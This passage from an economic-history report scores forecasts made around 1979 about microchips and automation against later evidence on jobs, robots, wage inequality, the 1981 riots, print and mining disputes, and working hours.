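| Hunt and Hunt: 100,000 to 200,000 jobs removed by 1990 | About 75,000 if each robot removed two | Untestable, but probably too high |
| Ayres and Miller: almost all operatives replaced by 2025 | Well over a million Americans still assemble products | Untestable, because they called it only conceivable |

OTA came closest to predicting the broad outcome. Its *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984) correctly predicted that the change "will not be precipitous" and that factory automation need not cause significant national unemployment in the 1980s or 1990s. OTA expected automation to remove more jobs in the factories that used it than it created among equipment makers, and thought that changes in demand mattered much more than either. The report also covered computer-controlled machines other than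 robots, citing a West German study which projected that groups of machine tools under a single computer would displace only 1,000 to 3,000 people by 1990, less than 1 per cent of metalworking jobs.

### Manufacturing's share of employment

According to a forecast attributed to the Stanford Research Institute, manufacturing would employ only 5 to 10 per cent of Americans by 2000. It employed about 13 per cent of workers on non-farm payrolls that year, or 14 per cent under the industry classification used in the 1980s. The share fell below 10 per cent around 2008, about eight years later than forecast, and was about 8 per cent in the mid-2020s.

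Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would again have given a better forecast. According to Alic and Harris, in *Employment lessons from the electronics industry* (1986), the share fell from 26 per cent in 1974 to 21 per cent in 1984. Another 16 years at the same pace gives 13 per cent for 2000.

The share of Americans working in factories fell before 2000 mostly because other kinds of work grew. The United States had about 19.4 million factory jobs in 1979 and 17.3 million in 2000, a loss of 11 per cent in two decades. The number then fell much faster, to 11.5 million in 2010, and has since recovered to between 12 and 13 million.

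### Watches, televisions, telephone exchanges and newspapers

In a few industries, jobs disappeared as fast as the pessimists feared. The Swiss watch industry employed about 90,000 people in 1970 and little more than 30,000 by the mid-1980s. A quartz watch keeps time with a vibrating crystal and a chip, so it needs few of the wheels and springs that Swiss workers made and adjusted. Japanese firms, and for a time American ones, sold such watches more cheaply. The dollar also lost more than half its value against the franc during the 1970s, which made Swiss watches more expensive for American buyers. The industry recovered partly by copying its competitors' methods, with the 51-part plastic Swatch of 1983, and partly by selling mechanical watches as luxuries. It now employs about 65,000 people.

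American television factories nearly doubled their output between 1971 and 1981, from 5.4 million colour sets to 10.5 million, while their production workforce halved. Alic and Harris explain that manufacturers replaced many separate components with chips and transistors. One Panasonic set had 1,023 components in 1972, and its equivalent four years later had 488. Machines inserted many of those that were left. The arithmetic is

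change in jobs = change in output ÷ change in output per worker = 1.94 ÷ 3.73 = 0.52.

Part of the apparent gain in productivity came from moving work overseas. The US Department of Labor estimated that American firms had more than 30,000 people making parts and sub-assemblies in poorer countries, more than the number still making televisions in the United States. Alic and Harris considered import competition the main cause of the job losses, because it forced firms both to automate and to move work abroad.

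Telephone exchanges changed in a similar way. An old exchange contained thousands of moving switches that workers assembled and adjusted by hand, while an electronic one consisted largely of circuit boards. Western Electric, which made equipment for the American telephone company AT&T, roughly halved its manufacturing workforce between 1970 and 1976. British manufacturers also cut thousands of jobs, but some of those cuts came before the new exchanges. The Post Office, almost their only British customer, had overestimated the demand for telephones and reduced its orders in the mid-1970s.

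Computers let newspapers remove a whole stage of production. Compositors used to retype each article on a machine that cast the lines in hot metal. Once reporters typed into a computer, their own keystrokes could set the type. The *New York Times* printed its last hot-metal edition in July 1978. A 1974 agreement had guaranteed about 1,800 printers at the *Times* and the *Daily News* jobs for life in return for accepting the machines, so the trade there shrank mainly through retirement. In Britain, the print unions held off the same change at most national papers until 1986.

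In all four industries, the chip eliminated most of a task instead of speeding up part of it, and customers did not buy enough extra to offset the labour saved. The price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent, was too low. It has to be at least one to keep employment steady if prices fall in line with the labour needed. Few households wanted four televisions in 1981, and cheaper typesetting hardly affected the price of a newspaper. Three of the four also lost work to foreign producers or plants, or because a customer cancelled orders, so the chip did not cause all of their job losses.

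Demand for chips and computers was far more elastic. According to Alic and Harris, American employment fell by about 42,000 in consumer electronics between 1974 and 1984 but rose by about 125,000 in microelectronics and 244,000 in computer manufacturing. Jobs grew in those two industries even though productivity rose faster there than in television manufacturing. Anyone who generalised from watches and newspapers, two of the five industries Barron and Curnow studied, was therefore likely to overestimate job losses elsewhere.

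### Later estimates of what robots did

Economists have estimated the effect of robots by comparing places, industries and firms, because comparisons of whole countries are unreliable. South Korea, for example, has 1,066 robots for every 10,000 factory employees, the highest figure in the world according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), and very low unemployment, but it differs from other countries in many other ways. Most of the studies use data that begin in 1993, so their results cannot be used to score a forecast for 1990 directly, though they do indicate how many jobs a robot removes.

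In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had before the period began and the number of robots those industries adopted in Europe. An area full of car factories, for example, counts as highly exposed because European car makers bought many robots. They used these measures because local managers did not control them, whereas a factory might buy robots for the same reason that it is hiring or shrinking.

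"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of American adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, with an estimated loss of roughly 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. These estimates are net of gains elsewhere from cheaper goods. The effect was small compared with the recession after 2007, when the share of adults in work fell by more than four percentage points.

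Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues found different results for Germany in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), which used a similar method with employment records from 1994 to 2014. Each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for them, and total employment did not fall. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. Many of them moved to other work at the same plant, and employers hired fewer young people. Hunt and Hunt had feared this loss of hiring in 1983, and had used the same figure of two jobs per robot.

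Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries, most of them European, and also found no significant fall in total employment. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Findings for Europe also differ from one another. In 2018, Francesco Chiacchio and colleagues at Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, applied the American method to six European Union countries and found that employment fell by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, close to the American figure.

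German works councils, which give employees a say in dismissals, may explain part of the difference, and so may Germany's success in exporting cars and machinery. Results may also vary because of which firms are studied. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found in 2020 that French manufacturers that bought robots expanded their workforces while their competitors shrank, and that employment across the industry fell. A survey of robot users alone will therefore make robots look good for jobs, a weakness that the Policy Studies Institute's factory surveys shared.

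The United States added about 30,000 robots between 1982 and 1991. If these estimates of two to 3.3 jobs lost per robot also held then, which is uncertain, the robots would have removed 60,000 to 100,000 jobs. Total employment rose by about 18 million over the same period.

### Automation or trade?

Robots are only one form of automation, so a small effect from robots does not rule out a large one from automation as a whole. Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University estimated in 2015 that productivity growth caused about 87 per cent of American factory job losses between 2000 and 2010, and trade 13 per cent. They calculated how many workers factories would have needed in 2010 if productivity had stayed at its 2000 level. Hunt and Hunt had made a similar calculation, which gave 4.6 million lost jobs, to warn against looking at productivity in isolation. Higher productivity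 can win customers, and competition from imports can raise average productivity by closing the least efficient plants.

In 2018, Susan Houseman of the Upjohn Institute found little evidence that automation was the main cause of factory job losses after 2000. Much of the measured growth in factory productivity came from the computer industry, where statisticians count a faster computer as more output. A factory that makes the same number of computers with the same staff therefore appears more productive when the computers get faster, though no machine has replaced anyone. Output in the rest of manufacturing grew much more slowly.

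Estimates of the effect of trade also account for only part of the loss. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to imports from China. In a later study with Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that these imports eliminated about one million factory jobs between 1999 and 2011, and two million or more jobs across the economy. Most of the 5.7 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 were therefore lost because of other imports, automation, weak demand and the recession of 2008, and economists have not agreed on how many to attribute to each.

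In the years the microchip forecasters were writing about, the exchange rate affected factory jobs more than robots did. The economists William Branson and James Love estimated that the dollar's steep rise between 1980 and 1985 eliminated about a million manufacturing jobs. That is at least ten times the number likely lost to the robots installed during the whole decade.

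## Who gained and who lost?

In the decades after 1979, professionals and managers did well in most rich countries, while people in middle-paid clerical and factory jobs lost ground. Hardly anyone predicted exactly this pattern, but several of the pessimists expected incomes to become more unequal, and they were more accurate about that than about the number of jobs.

### Leontief and the horses

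Before his model of American industries appeared, Wassily Leontief made a broader argument about who would receive the income that machines produced. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced. If ten horses bring in a harvest of 100 tonnes, output per horse is ten tonnes. If the farmer then buys tractors and brings in the same harvest with only two horses, output per horse rises to 50 tonnes, even though the farmer needs fewer horses. Rising output per worker therefore does not prove that workers are becoming more valuable.

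He went further in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who followed specific instructions. Lower wages would only delay this, because machines could keep improving while wages could fall only so far. He compared this to horses, a few of which might have kept working for longer on smaller rations of oats. Displaced workers would move into services until services made up most of the economy. Competition would then push down both wages and labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital.

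Leontief thought people could avoid the horses' fate because they can vote. The American manufacturing week had shrunk from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and then stopped shrinking. He wanted governments to help shorten it again and to supplement wages with other income. Otherwise, he wrote in *Scientific American* in 1982, "everyone would starve in Paradise." His example of a painless transition was an Iowa farm family who worked far fewer hours than fifty years earlier but lived better, because they owned the machines. The economist Timothy Taylor objects on his blog, Conversable Economist, that about nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left farming in the meantime.

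The history of horses also supports a more hopeful reading. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of American horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways were replacing stagecoaches. According to the online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one within about three years, but passengers and goods still had to reach the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine, however, could do nearly all of a horse's jobs, and by 1960 the American horse population had fallen by 85 per cent.

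Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are least bad relative to machines. The same essay shows why comparative advantage did not save the horse. Suppose a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles a day, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul ten more ton-miles. But the farmer will still get rid of the horse if that extra haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep.

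In the two decades after Leontief wrote, the microchip replaced people in some tasks and created work for them in others, and employment grew.

His forecast for labour's share was more accurate. In the American business sector, labour's share stayed between about 60 and 65 per cent until the early 2000s, fell by around six points over the following decade and has not recovered. In 2014 the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman attributed about half of a similar worldwide decline to cheaper investment goods, including computers. Others blame imports, the growth of a few dominant firms, or the way statisticians treat software and housing. Although British firms bought the same computers, Britain had no comparable fall after 2000.

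Contrary to what Leontief expected, average wages did not fall, but some workers gained little. After inflation, the median American man working full time earned only slightly more in the mid-2020s than in 1979, while the median woman earned about a third more.

Leontief was wrong about trade. He expected automation to reduce wages' share of costs and so bring industries such as simple electronics back from Korea and Taiwan to the richest countries. Over the next three decades, manufacturers instead moved far more work to Asia.

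### Why the middle shrank

Leontief's remark about workers who follow instructions is close to the explanation many economists later gave for job polarisation, in which well-paid and badly paid occupations grow while those in the middle shrink. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out this explanation in 2003. Someone has to write down every step of a task before a computer can be programmed to do it. That is possible for "routine" tasks such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, which made up much of the work in middle-paid jobs.

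Autor (2015) explains in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that two other kinds of work were hard to program because people do them without being able to state the rules they follow. One is abstract tasks, such as diagnosing an illness or persuading a client, which are mostly found in well-paid jobs, and the other is manual tasks, such as cleaning a room or caring for an old person, which are mostly found in badly paid ones.

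Computers also raise the value of some of the work they leave to people. Suppose a job has two steps that must both succeed, and each succeeds half the time. Making the second step perfectly reliable raises the chance of success from 25 to 50 per cent. If a machine has already made the first step perfect, the same improvement raises the chance from 50 to 100 per cent, so a person who can do the second step well is worth twice as much.

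Whether a worker's pay rises depends on how many others can do the work and how much more of it customers want. Training a new doctor or lawyer takes years, and demand for their services kept growing, so their pay rose. Cleaning jobs also multiplied, but people who had lost factory or office jobs could take them, which held wages down. Autor therefore did not expect the pay of low-wage workers to keep rising along with the number of jobs. Their pay rose in the tight labour market of the 1990s and fell after 2000.

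Autor, Levy and Murnane combined US government descriptions of each occupation's tasks with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They found that industries that computerised faster also moved away from routine tasks faster, and they estimated that such changes in tasks could explain about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards graduates after 1970. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found that the share of middle-paid jobs in Britain, many of them routine, fell between 1975 and 1999.

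Later counts are consistent with this. According to Autor, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs made up 60 per cent of American employment in 1979, 49 per cent in 2007 and 46 per cent in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010 the share of middle-paid jobs fell in all 16 European countries for which he reports figures. The fall ranged from 5 percentage points in Portugal to 15 in Ireland, which suggests that the countries had a cause in common but that other factors also mattered.

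### Wages, unions and trade

A change in the mix of jobs does not by itself explain the rise in wage inequality. In 1979 an American at the ninetieth percentile of pay earned somewhat less than four times as much as one at the tenth. By the mid-2010s the ratio was about five. The ratio rose from about 3 to 3.5 in Britain and fell slightly in France.

Mishel and Bivens (2017), in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, deny that automation caused the rise in American wage inequality. Investment in new technology was rapid from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s and again in the late 1990s, when pay rose for nearly everyone. It was slower from 1973 to 1995 and after 2002, when most people's wages stagnated. They add that most wage inequality is between people in the same occupation, and that in the 2000s jobs grew mainly in the worst-paid occupations while the gap between the top and the middle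 kept widening. They blame weaker unions, trade policy, poor labour standards and governments' failure to secure full employment. By their calculation, imports from China displaced four times as many American jobs each year between 1999 and 2007 as robots did.

There is good evidence for part of this. The sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld estimated in 2011 that the decline of unions explained between a fifth and a third of the growth in American wage inequality since 1973. Congress also left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation cut its value by nearly 30 per cent. France kept a high minimum wage and industry-wide pay agreements. Its offices and factories also computerised and the middle of its labour market also shrank, but wage inequality did not grow.

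The argument about occupations is weaker, because computers also change the work within an occupation. A secretary who now organises projects and one who still mostly types have the same job title but can earn very different amounts. Almost half of the effect that Autor, Levy and Murnane found came from changes in the work within occupations.

The strongest evidence for automation as a cause came in 2022, when Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose earlier study of robots had found only modest effects, used a much broader measure of automation. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace, and found that pay had fallen behind most in groups that had done routine work in industries that automated quickly. They estimated that these relative declines accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the wage structure between 1980 and 2016.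 Their estimate can't simply be added to Western and Rosenfeld's, because a factory worker whose job a machine could do also had less power to bargain over pay.

Computers therefore probably raised American wage inequality considerably, but the French figures suggest that minimum wages and unions largely determined how much the decline in middle-wage jobs increased pay inequality.

### Women, older workers and managers

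Most forecasters in 1979 were more specific than Leontief about who would lose. Zeman found broad agreement that women would be hurt most, that older workers would suffer because they could not easily retrain or move, and that among managers, middle managers would be hit hardest. Women were thought to be at risk because of the jobs they held. Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* listed the jobs that employers most wanted to automate, including those of typists, file clerks and bank tellers, and women held at least 90 per cent of them.

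Britain's Equal Opportunities Commission estimated that 170,000 office jobs would disappear by 1990, according to an MP's question in Hansard (1982). A leaflet from the Canadian Labour Congress, CLC (1981), repeated a prediction that automation could leave one million women unemployed by 1990. Canada had about half a million unemployed women in 1990, from all causes. The British estimate can't be checked if it covered jobs lost without subtracting jobs created, but total clerical employment in Britain did not fall during the 1980s.

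Women gained ground on men. American women working full-time earned about 62 per cent as much as men in 1979, 76 per cent in 2000 and 83 per cent in the mid-2020s, partly because men's pay stagnated. In Britain the share of working-age women with a job has risen from under 60 per cent in the late 1970s to about 72 per cent, though many of them work part-time.

The forecasters assumed that women would stay in the kinds of jobs they held in 1979. But younger women were getting degrees and moving into professional and managerial work, helped by anti-discrimination laws and later marriage. Among American women with less than ten years' experience, graduates worked 42 per cent of the hours in 1982 and 53 per cent in 2005, according to Autor. For men the figure was about 40 per cent in both 1975 and 2005. The forecasters' warning was right for a 50-year-old typist without a degree, who gained little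 from these changes.

Many older men did leave work in the 1980s, but mainly because heavy industry was closing and governments were paying people to retire. Technology also had some effect. In 1993 the economists Ann Bartel and Nachum Sicherman found that American workers retired earlier when the pace of technical change in their industry rose unexpectedly. In industries where change had long been fast, workers tended to retire later, because employers kept training them. The trend towards leaving work early later reversed, even as computers spread to almost every workplace. In France, the share of people aged 55 to 64 with a job rose from about 30 per cent in the late 1990s to about 60 per cent in 2024, after governments closed early retirement schemes and raised pension ages.

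The number of managers grew, contrary to the prediction, but the prediction was partly right about middle managers. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 large American firms and found that the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. Autor thinks many of the managers who lost their jobs this way had been processing routine information.

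### Were jobs stripped of skill?

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist Harry Braverman argued that managers use machines to take the planning out of a job, leaving workers with simple tasks that are easier to supervise and cost less in wages. Critics of the microchip took up the idea. Science for the People quoted a business expert who welcomed office electronics as a way to "enforce discipline and standardization". In a passage reproduced in media-studies.ca's *New World Disorder*, the Canadian writer Heather Menzies later argued that software entirely defined many of the new jobs.

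Early research did not settle whether automation raised or lowered the skill that jobs required. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987) describes a survey by Patricia Flynn of almost 200 case studies. New processes in factories often removed skilled jobs and created unskilled ones, while word and data processing in offices did the reverse. Researchers also disagreed about what counted as skill. When a machinist began monitoring a self-controlling machine instead, Flynn counted a loss of skill, but Larry Hirschhorn counted a gain, because the monitor had to understand a breakdown and react quickly.

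Researchers' findings also depended on when they visited. In insurance offices during the 1970s, computers split clerical work into narrow tasks such as entering data. By the mid-1980s, desktop machines let one clerk price, issue and update a policy. A researcher who studied only the first stage would have concluded that Braverman was right.

British surveys later measured both the qualifications that jobs required and the freedom they gave workers, which the debate had often confused. The share of jobs that required no qualifications fell from 38 per cent in 1986 to 28 per cent in 2006. The share of employees who said they had a great deal of influence over how they did their work also fell, from 57 per cent in 1992 to 43 per cent in 2001. Braverman's followers were wrong about qualifications but had a point about freedom, though targets and inspections probably reduced that freedom as well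 as computers.

### Were the pessimists right about inequality?

Optimists were less accurate about the distribution of earnings than about jobs. The National Academies panel was right in 1987 that technology would not bring mass unemployment. But it called reports of a vanishing middle class exaggerated and blamed unequal earnings mainly on slow growth and the large number of young workers. It expected the gap to narrow somewhat once the baby boomers had settled into work, but the gap kept widening. The panel also expected little change in the skills that employers would require, yet the pay advantage of American college graduates roughly doubled between 1979 and the early 2010s. It was closer to right in hoping that faster productivity growth would help, since pay rose at all levels in the late 1990s.

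Few of the forecasts about who would gain or lose included both a date and a figure, so the table gives the direction of later events as well as a verdict.

| Forecast | Verdict | Later direction |
|---|---|---|
| Leontief: labour's share of income falls | Untestable | Right for the United States after 2000 |
| Leontief: wages fall | Untestable | Wrong on average |
| Leontief: industries return from low-wage countries | Untestable | Wrong |
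| Cooley: a small elite works above a displaced mass | Untestable | Wrong about work, partly right about income |
| CLC: a million unemployed women in Canada, 1990 | Wrong | Women's employment rose |
| Women lose most | Untestable | Wrong |
| Older workers lose most | Untestable | Right until the mid-1990s, mostly for other reasons |
| Middle managers are hit hardest | Untestable | Wrong for managers as a whole |
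| Jobs lose their skill | Untestable | Wrong about qualifications, closer on control |
| National Academies: earnings inequality eases | Untestable | Wrong |

The pessimists have a better record on inequality partly because of this vagueness. Jenkins and Sherman gave a number that anyone could check, while Mike Cooley, a British trade unionist, warned in 1979 of a "New Feudalism" without saying when it would come or how many people would be displaced. Predicting only that incomes will become less equal is much easier than predicting by how much. Even so, the pessimists guessed better than the National Academies, which had far more evidence.

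Leontief saw that computers would take over work that followed instructions, and that the gains might go to people who owned the machines. But he expected people to lose income because they could not find work, and most of the growth in wage inequality was between people who had jobs. He also wrote that less skilled workers would often lose their jobs first, but cleaning and care jobs multiplied while skilled printers and bookkeepers lost theirs. He said little about the workers whom computers would make more valuable, and did not foresee how much imports and weaker unions would add to wage inequality.

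These errors affect how useful his remedies would have been. A shorter working week shares out jobs when there are too few of them, but it would have done little for a full-time cleaner on low pay. His other proposal, to supplement wages with public money, would have helped the cleaner more.

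## Did social upheaval follow?

Very little of the predicted upheaval came. Britain had riots in 1981 and two bitter industrial disputes between 1984 and 1987, but only the print dispute at Wapping centred on new technology. By the 1990s strikes had become rare. Working hours fell slowly, though forecasters had expected them to halve. There is better evidence that automation moved some votes towards populist parties, but the effects were modest and came decades after the forecasts.

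### What forecasters expected

Nora and Minc feared that France would repeat an old pattern of resisting change until it exploded. They thought the country could adapt within ten years without this "inflexibility/explosion" sequence if the government corrected the imbalances in time. In the longer run they expected conflict to spread from the workplace to cities, hospitals and schools, and saw the student riots of 1968 as an early sign. They also asked whether people would stop valuing work once society needed less of it, but did not answer.

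Leontief expected lasting unemployment to bring an "inevitable increase in the social tensions". He did not say how to measure these tensions or when they would appear.

The 1979 Conservative pamphlet that had dismissed the threat to jobs used the most violent language. According to the text in Computer Weekly, it warned that Britain would risk "bloodshed, revolution and the '1984 state'" if it used chips only to provide the same services more cheaply. The pamphlet also said that a worker who fought to keep an outdated job was being rational, because moving house was difficult and changing employers could cost him most of his pension. It predicted "machine-wrecking, sabotage and opposition" unless the government removed such barriers, and said Britain had at most ten years to retrain three to five million people.

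Jenkins and Sherman hoped to turn the collapse of work into an "Ascent to Leisure", a phrase Zeman quotes, and thought Britain had at most five years to change its attitude to jobs. According to *Chippy*, Paterson's (1979) review of their book, they proposed a much shorter working week and an income for the unemployed equal to average earnings. They believed the wealth from microchips would let Britain support five million unemployed people without becoming totalitarian. This was a political programme, so it can't be scored as a forecast of shorter hours.

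Other writers did forecast shorter hours. In *The Mighty Micro* (1979), a popular book and television series, the British computer scientist Christopher Evans predicted a twenty-hour week and retirement at fifty. Granter's *A dream of ease* (2008), a history of such predictions, recounts that the management writer Charles Handy expected lifetime working hours to halve from 100,000 to 50,000. Handy compared working 47 hours a week, 47 weeks a year, for 47 years, which comes to about 104,000 hours, with 37 of each, which comes to about 51,000. In *The Microelectronics Revolution, Job Displacement, and the Future of Work* (1987), the American law professor Lewis Solomon wrote that work might be "dethroned" from its central place in society.

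| Forecast | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nora and Minc: an explosion if the government fails to act | Ten years | Untestable |
| Leontief: social tensions rise | None | Untestable |
| Conservative pamphlet: risk of revolution if firms only cut costs | None | Untestable |
| Conservative pamphlet: machine-wrecking unless workers can change jobs easily | About ten years | Wrong |
| Evans: a twenty-hour week and retirement at fifty | About 2000 | Wrong |
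| Handy: lifetime working hours halve | About a generation | Wrong |
| Solomon: work may lose its central place | None | Untestable |

### The riots of 1981

In April 1981 young people, many of them black, fought the police for three days in Brixton, in south London. In July riots broke out in Toxteth in Liverpool, Moss Side in Manchester and many other places. Unemployment had risen fast over the previous year, so the riots looked like what the pessimists had predicted.

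The 1981 riots in Britain had more to do with policing than with the microchip. In the week before the Brixton riot, plain-clothes officers had stopped nearly a thousand people there in an operation against street crime. Lord Scarman, the judge who led the official inquiry, described the riot as an outburst of anger against the police in a district with bad housing, racial discrimination and very high unemployment among young black men. Rex (1982), in *The 1981 Urban Riots in Britain*, thought mass unemployment might have triggered the riots, but saw the basic conflict as one between alienated young people and a society that the police represented.

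The timing also suggests that unemployment alone was not enough to cause riots. Unemployment was higher in 1983 and 1984 than in 1981, yet those years had no comparable wave of riots. Rioting returned to Brixton and spread to Tottenham in the autumn of 1985 after police shot one black woman and another died during a police search. Since the recession had caused most of the unemployment, chips can have contributed very little to the riots. Liverpool's docks had lost thousands of jobs to shipping containers and to the shift of British trade towards Europe, neither of which depended on microchips.

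In many towns mass unemployment produced no unrest. *On the dole*, a London Review of Books article based on visits to Sunderland and Liverpool, described "eerie quietness" and a sense of dependency. Researchers who wondered whether unemployment would make people revolutionary had seen the same thing fifty years earlier in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers read less, walked more slowly and dropped out of politics.

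### The miners and the printers

Strikes in Britain fell from an average of about 13 million lost working days a year in the 1970s to 7 million in the 1980s and less than 1 million in the 1990s. The two worst years of the forecast period were 1979, with 29 million days lost, and 1984, with 27 million. The strikes of 1979 were mostly about pay at a time of high inflation.

The miners' strike accounts for most of the days lost in 1984. It began in March, when the National Coal Board announced plans to close about 20 pits and cut 20,000 jobs, and it ended a year later in defeat for the union. The dispute was about whether the state should keep paying for pits that lost money. Technology played a smaller part. The Coal Board had been installing MINOS, a computer system that monitored and controlled underground machinery, and researchers at Bradford University had warned before the strike that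 it would let the Board produce its coal from fewer pits with far fewer men. This gave miners another reason to doubt that the closures would stop at 20. But cheap imported coal, falling demand and a government determined to beat the union would probably have led to a strike even without MINOS.

Newspapers were the industry where people fought over the new technology itself. *The Times* stopped printing for almost a year from November 1978 because of a dispute over staffing and new equipment. Paterson took the stoppage as a sign that ordinary union members did not share Jenkins and Sherman's optimism, and he thought their book underplayed how unions would react.

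In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's News International moved its four national papers overnight to a new computerised plant at Wapping in east London. About 5,500 printers and other staff went on strike, and the company dismissed them. Pickets and police clashed outside the plant for a year, and the police made more than a thousand arrests, but the papers kept coming out. New technology played a large part because it let the company print without the compositors, but the company also needed members of the electricians' union to run the plant and lorries to deliver the papers in place of the railways. It also needed recent laws against sympathy strikes, which allowed a court to seize the funds of one of the print unions.

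Union membership in Britain fell from about 13 million in 1979 to 8 million in 2000, which few people had forecast. Unions lost members as factories and mines closed, new employers in services seldom recognised them, and the government restricted what unions could do. Computers were probably not the main cause, because unions did not shrink everywhere. In Sweden, where unions help run unemployment insurance, about four in five employees belonged to a union in both 1979 and 2000.

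### Technology agreements

Most unions bargained over the new machines. David Cockcroft, head of research at the clerical union APEX, said that judging microelectronics by job losses was "like viewing the invention of the wheel in terms of road accidents", according to Harman, who disapproved. APEX was one of the first British unions to negotiate technology agreements, which set conditions for installing new equipment. In a typical agreement, managers promised to consult the union, retrain staff and avoid compulsory redundancies. The Trades Union Congress's 1979 checklist for negotiators also included shorter hours and no change until both sides had agreed.

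In 1975, Norway's main union and employers' federations signed a national agreement that obliged firms to explain planned computer systems early and in plain language. Workers could elect their own representative for computing matters, and a 1977 law gave them the right to receive training and to help design the systems they would use.

Robin Williams and Fred Steward analysed about 240 British union agreements on new technology, signed between 1977 and 1983. They found that most covered office staff, and that few shortened hours or gave unions a say before managers had chosen the equipment. Unions signed fewer agreements as unemployment weakened their position.

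Zeman criticised the pessimists for ignoring resistance. He thought that office workers facing mass dismissal would organise, that middle managers would protect their own jobs and that a fearful public would slow the technology down. In one survey he cited, 71 per cent of people believed that computers created unemployment and 24 per cent that they created jobs. He also listed a shortage of people who knew how to use the technology as an obstacle.

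A lack of qualified staff hindered new technology in British workplaces much more often than worker opposition did. In a Policy Studies Institute survey of factories, reported by The Press, 45 per cent of the 776 workplaces that had introduced new technology by 1985 named a lack of qualified staff as a main obstacle, while only 7 per cent named shop-floor or union opposition. The researchers called Fleet Street, the home of the national newspapers, an exception. About 70 per cent of office staff had welcomed word processors.

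The 7 per cent is probably somewhat too low, since the 776 factories would not include any whose managers had given up because of union opposition. But opposition was twice as common in France and West Germany, and West German factories had adopted slightly more of the technology than British ones. A separate survey of about 2,000 British workplaces in 1984 also found that workers and their shop stewards had usually supported technical change. Technology agreements therefore probably affected how firms introduced computers more than how fast. Norway, which had the strongest agreements, became one of Europe's heaviest users of computers.

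### Working hours

A twenty-hour week with seven weeks of holiday comes to 900 hours a year. The average worker in 2000, the end of Evans's period, did far more:

| Country | Hours per worker, 1979 | Hours per worker, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 1,800 | about 1,700 |
| France | about 1,800 | about 1,550 |
| West Germany | about 1,750 | about 1,450 |
| United States | about 1,830 | about 1,830 |

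Part of the fall in European working hours came from the growth of part-time work. Hours in Britain had fallen faster before the microchip than after it. If they had kept falling after 1980 as they had since the war, British workers would have been on course for a 30-hour week by 2040, according to a New Economics Foundation analysis reproduced in Futures Forum's *How can we explain the unfulfilled promises of 1968?* (2019). Granter notes that the American futurologist Herman Kahn made a more modest forecast in 1967, expecting annual hours to fall from 2,000 to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000. The American figure was in the middle of that range.

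Lifetime working hours fell by about half as much as Handy expected. A Briton who works 39 hours a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 20 to 65 works about 79,000 hours in total.

Most of the leisure that people gained came in retirement. In *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2021) estimated that the hours a British person could expect to have for leisure and housework over a lifetime rose by 58 per cent between 1931 and 2011, mainly because people lived longer and spent much longer in retirement. John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 predicted a 15-hour week, would have expected a smaller rise. Longer retirement also helps to explain why the 15-hour week did not come, since people have to work longer hours beforehand to save for it.

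Some writers claimed instead that people were working more than ever. Granter argued in 2008 that working hours were getting longer in Britain and America. But people's own reports of long hours are unreliable. When researchers compared Americans' answers with time diaries, they found that those who said they worked 75 hours a week or more had overstated their hours by about 25, according to Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014).

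France tried hardest to shorten the working week by law. According to Zeman, French unions were already using Nora and Minc's report in 1979 to support their claim for a 35-hour week. In 1982 the new Socialist government cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39 and added a fifth week of paid holiday. Another left-wing government introduced the 35-hour week in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees, and two years later for smaller ones. The law was meant to share out jobs, as Jenkins and Sherman had wanted. It set the point at which overtime begins but did not forbid longer hours, so full-time employees still work about 39 hours a week on average.

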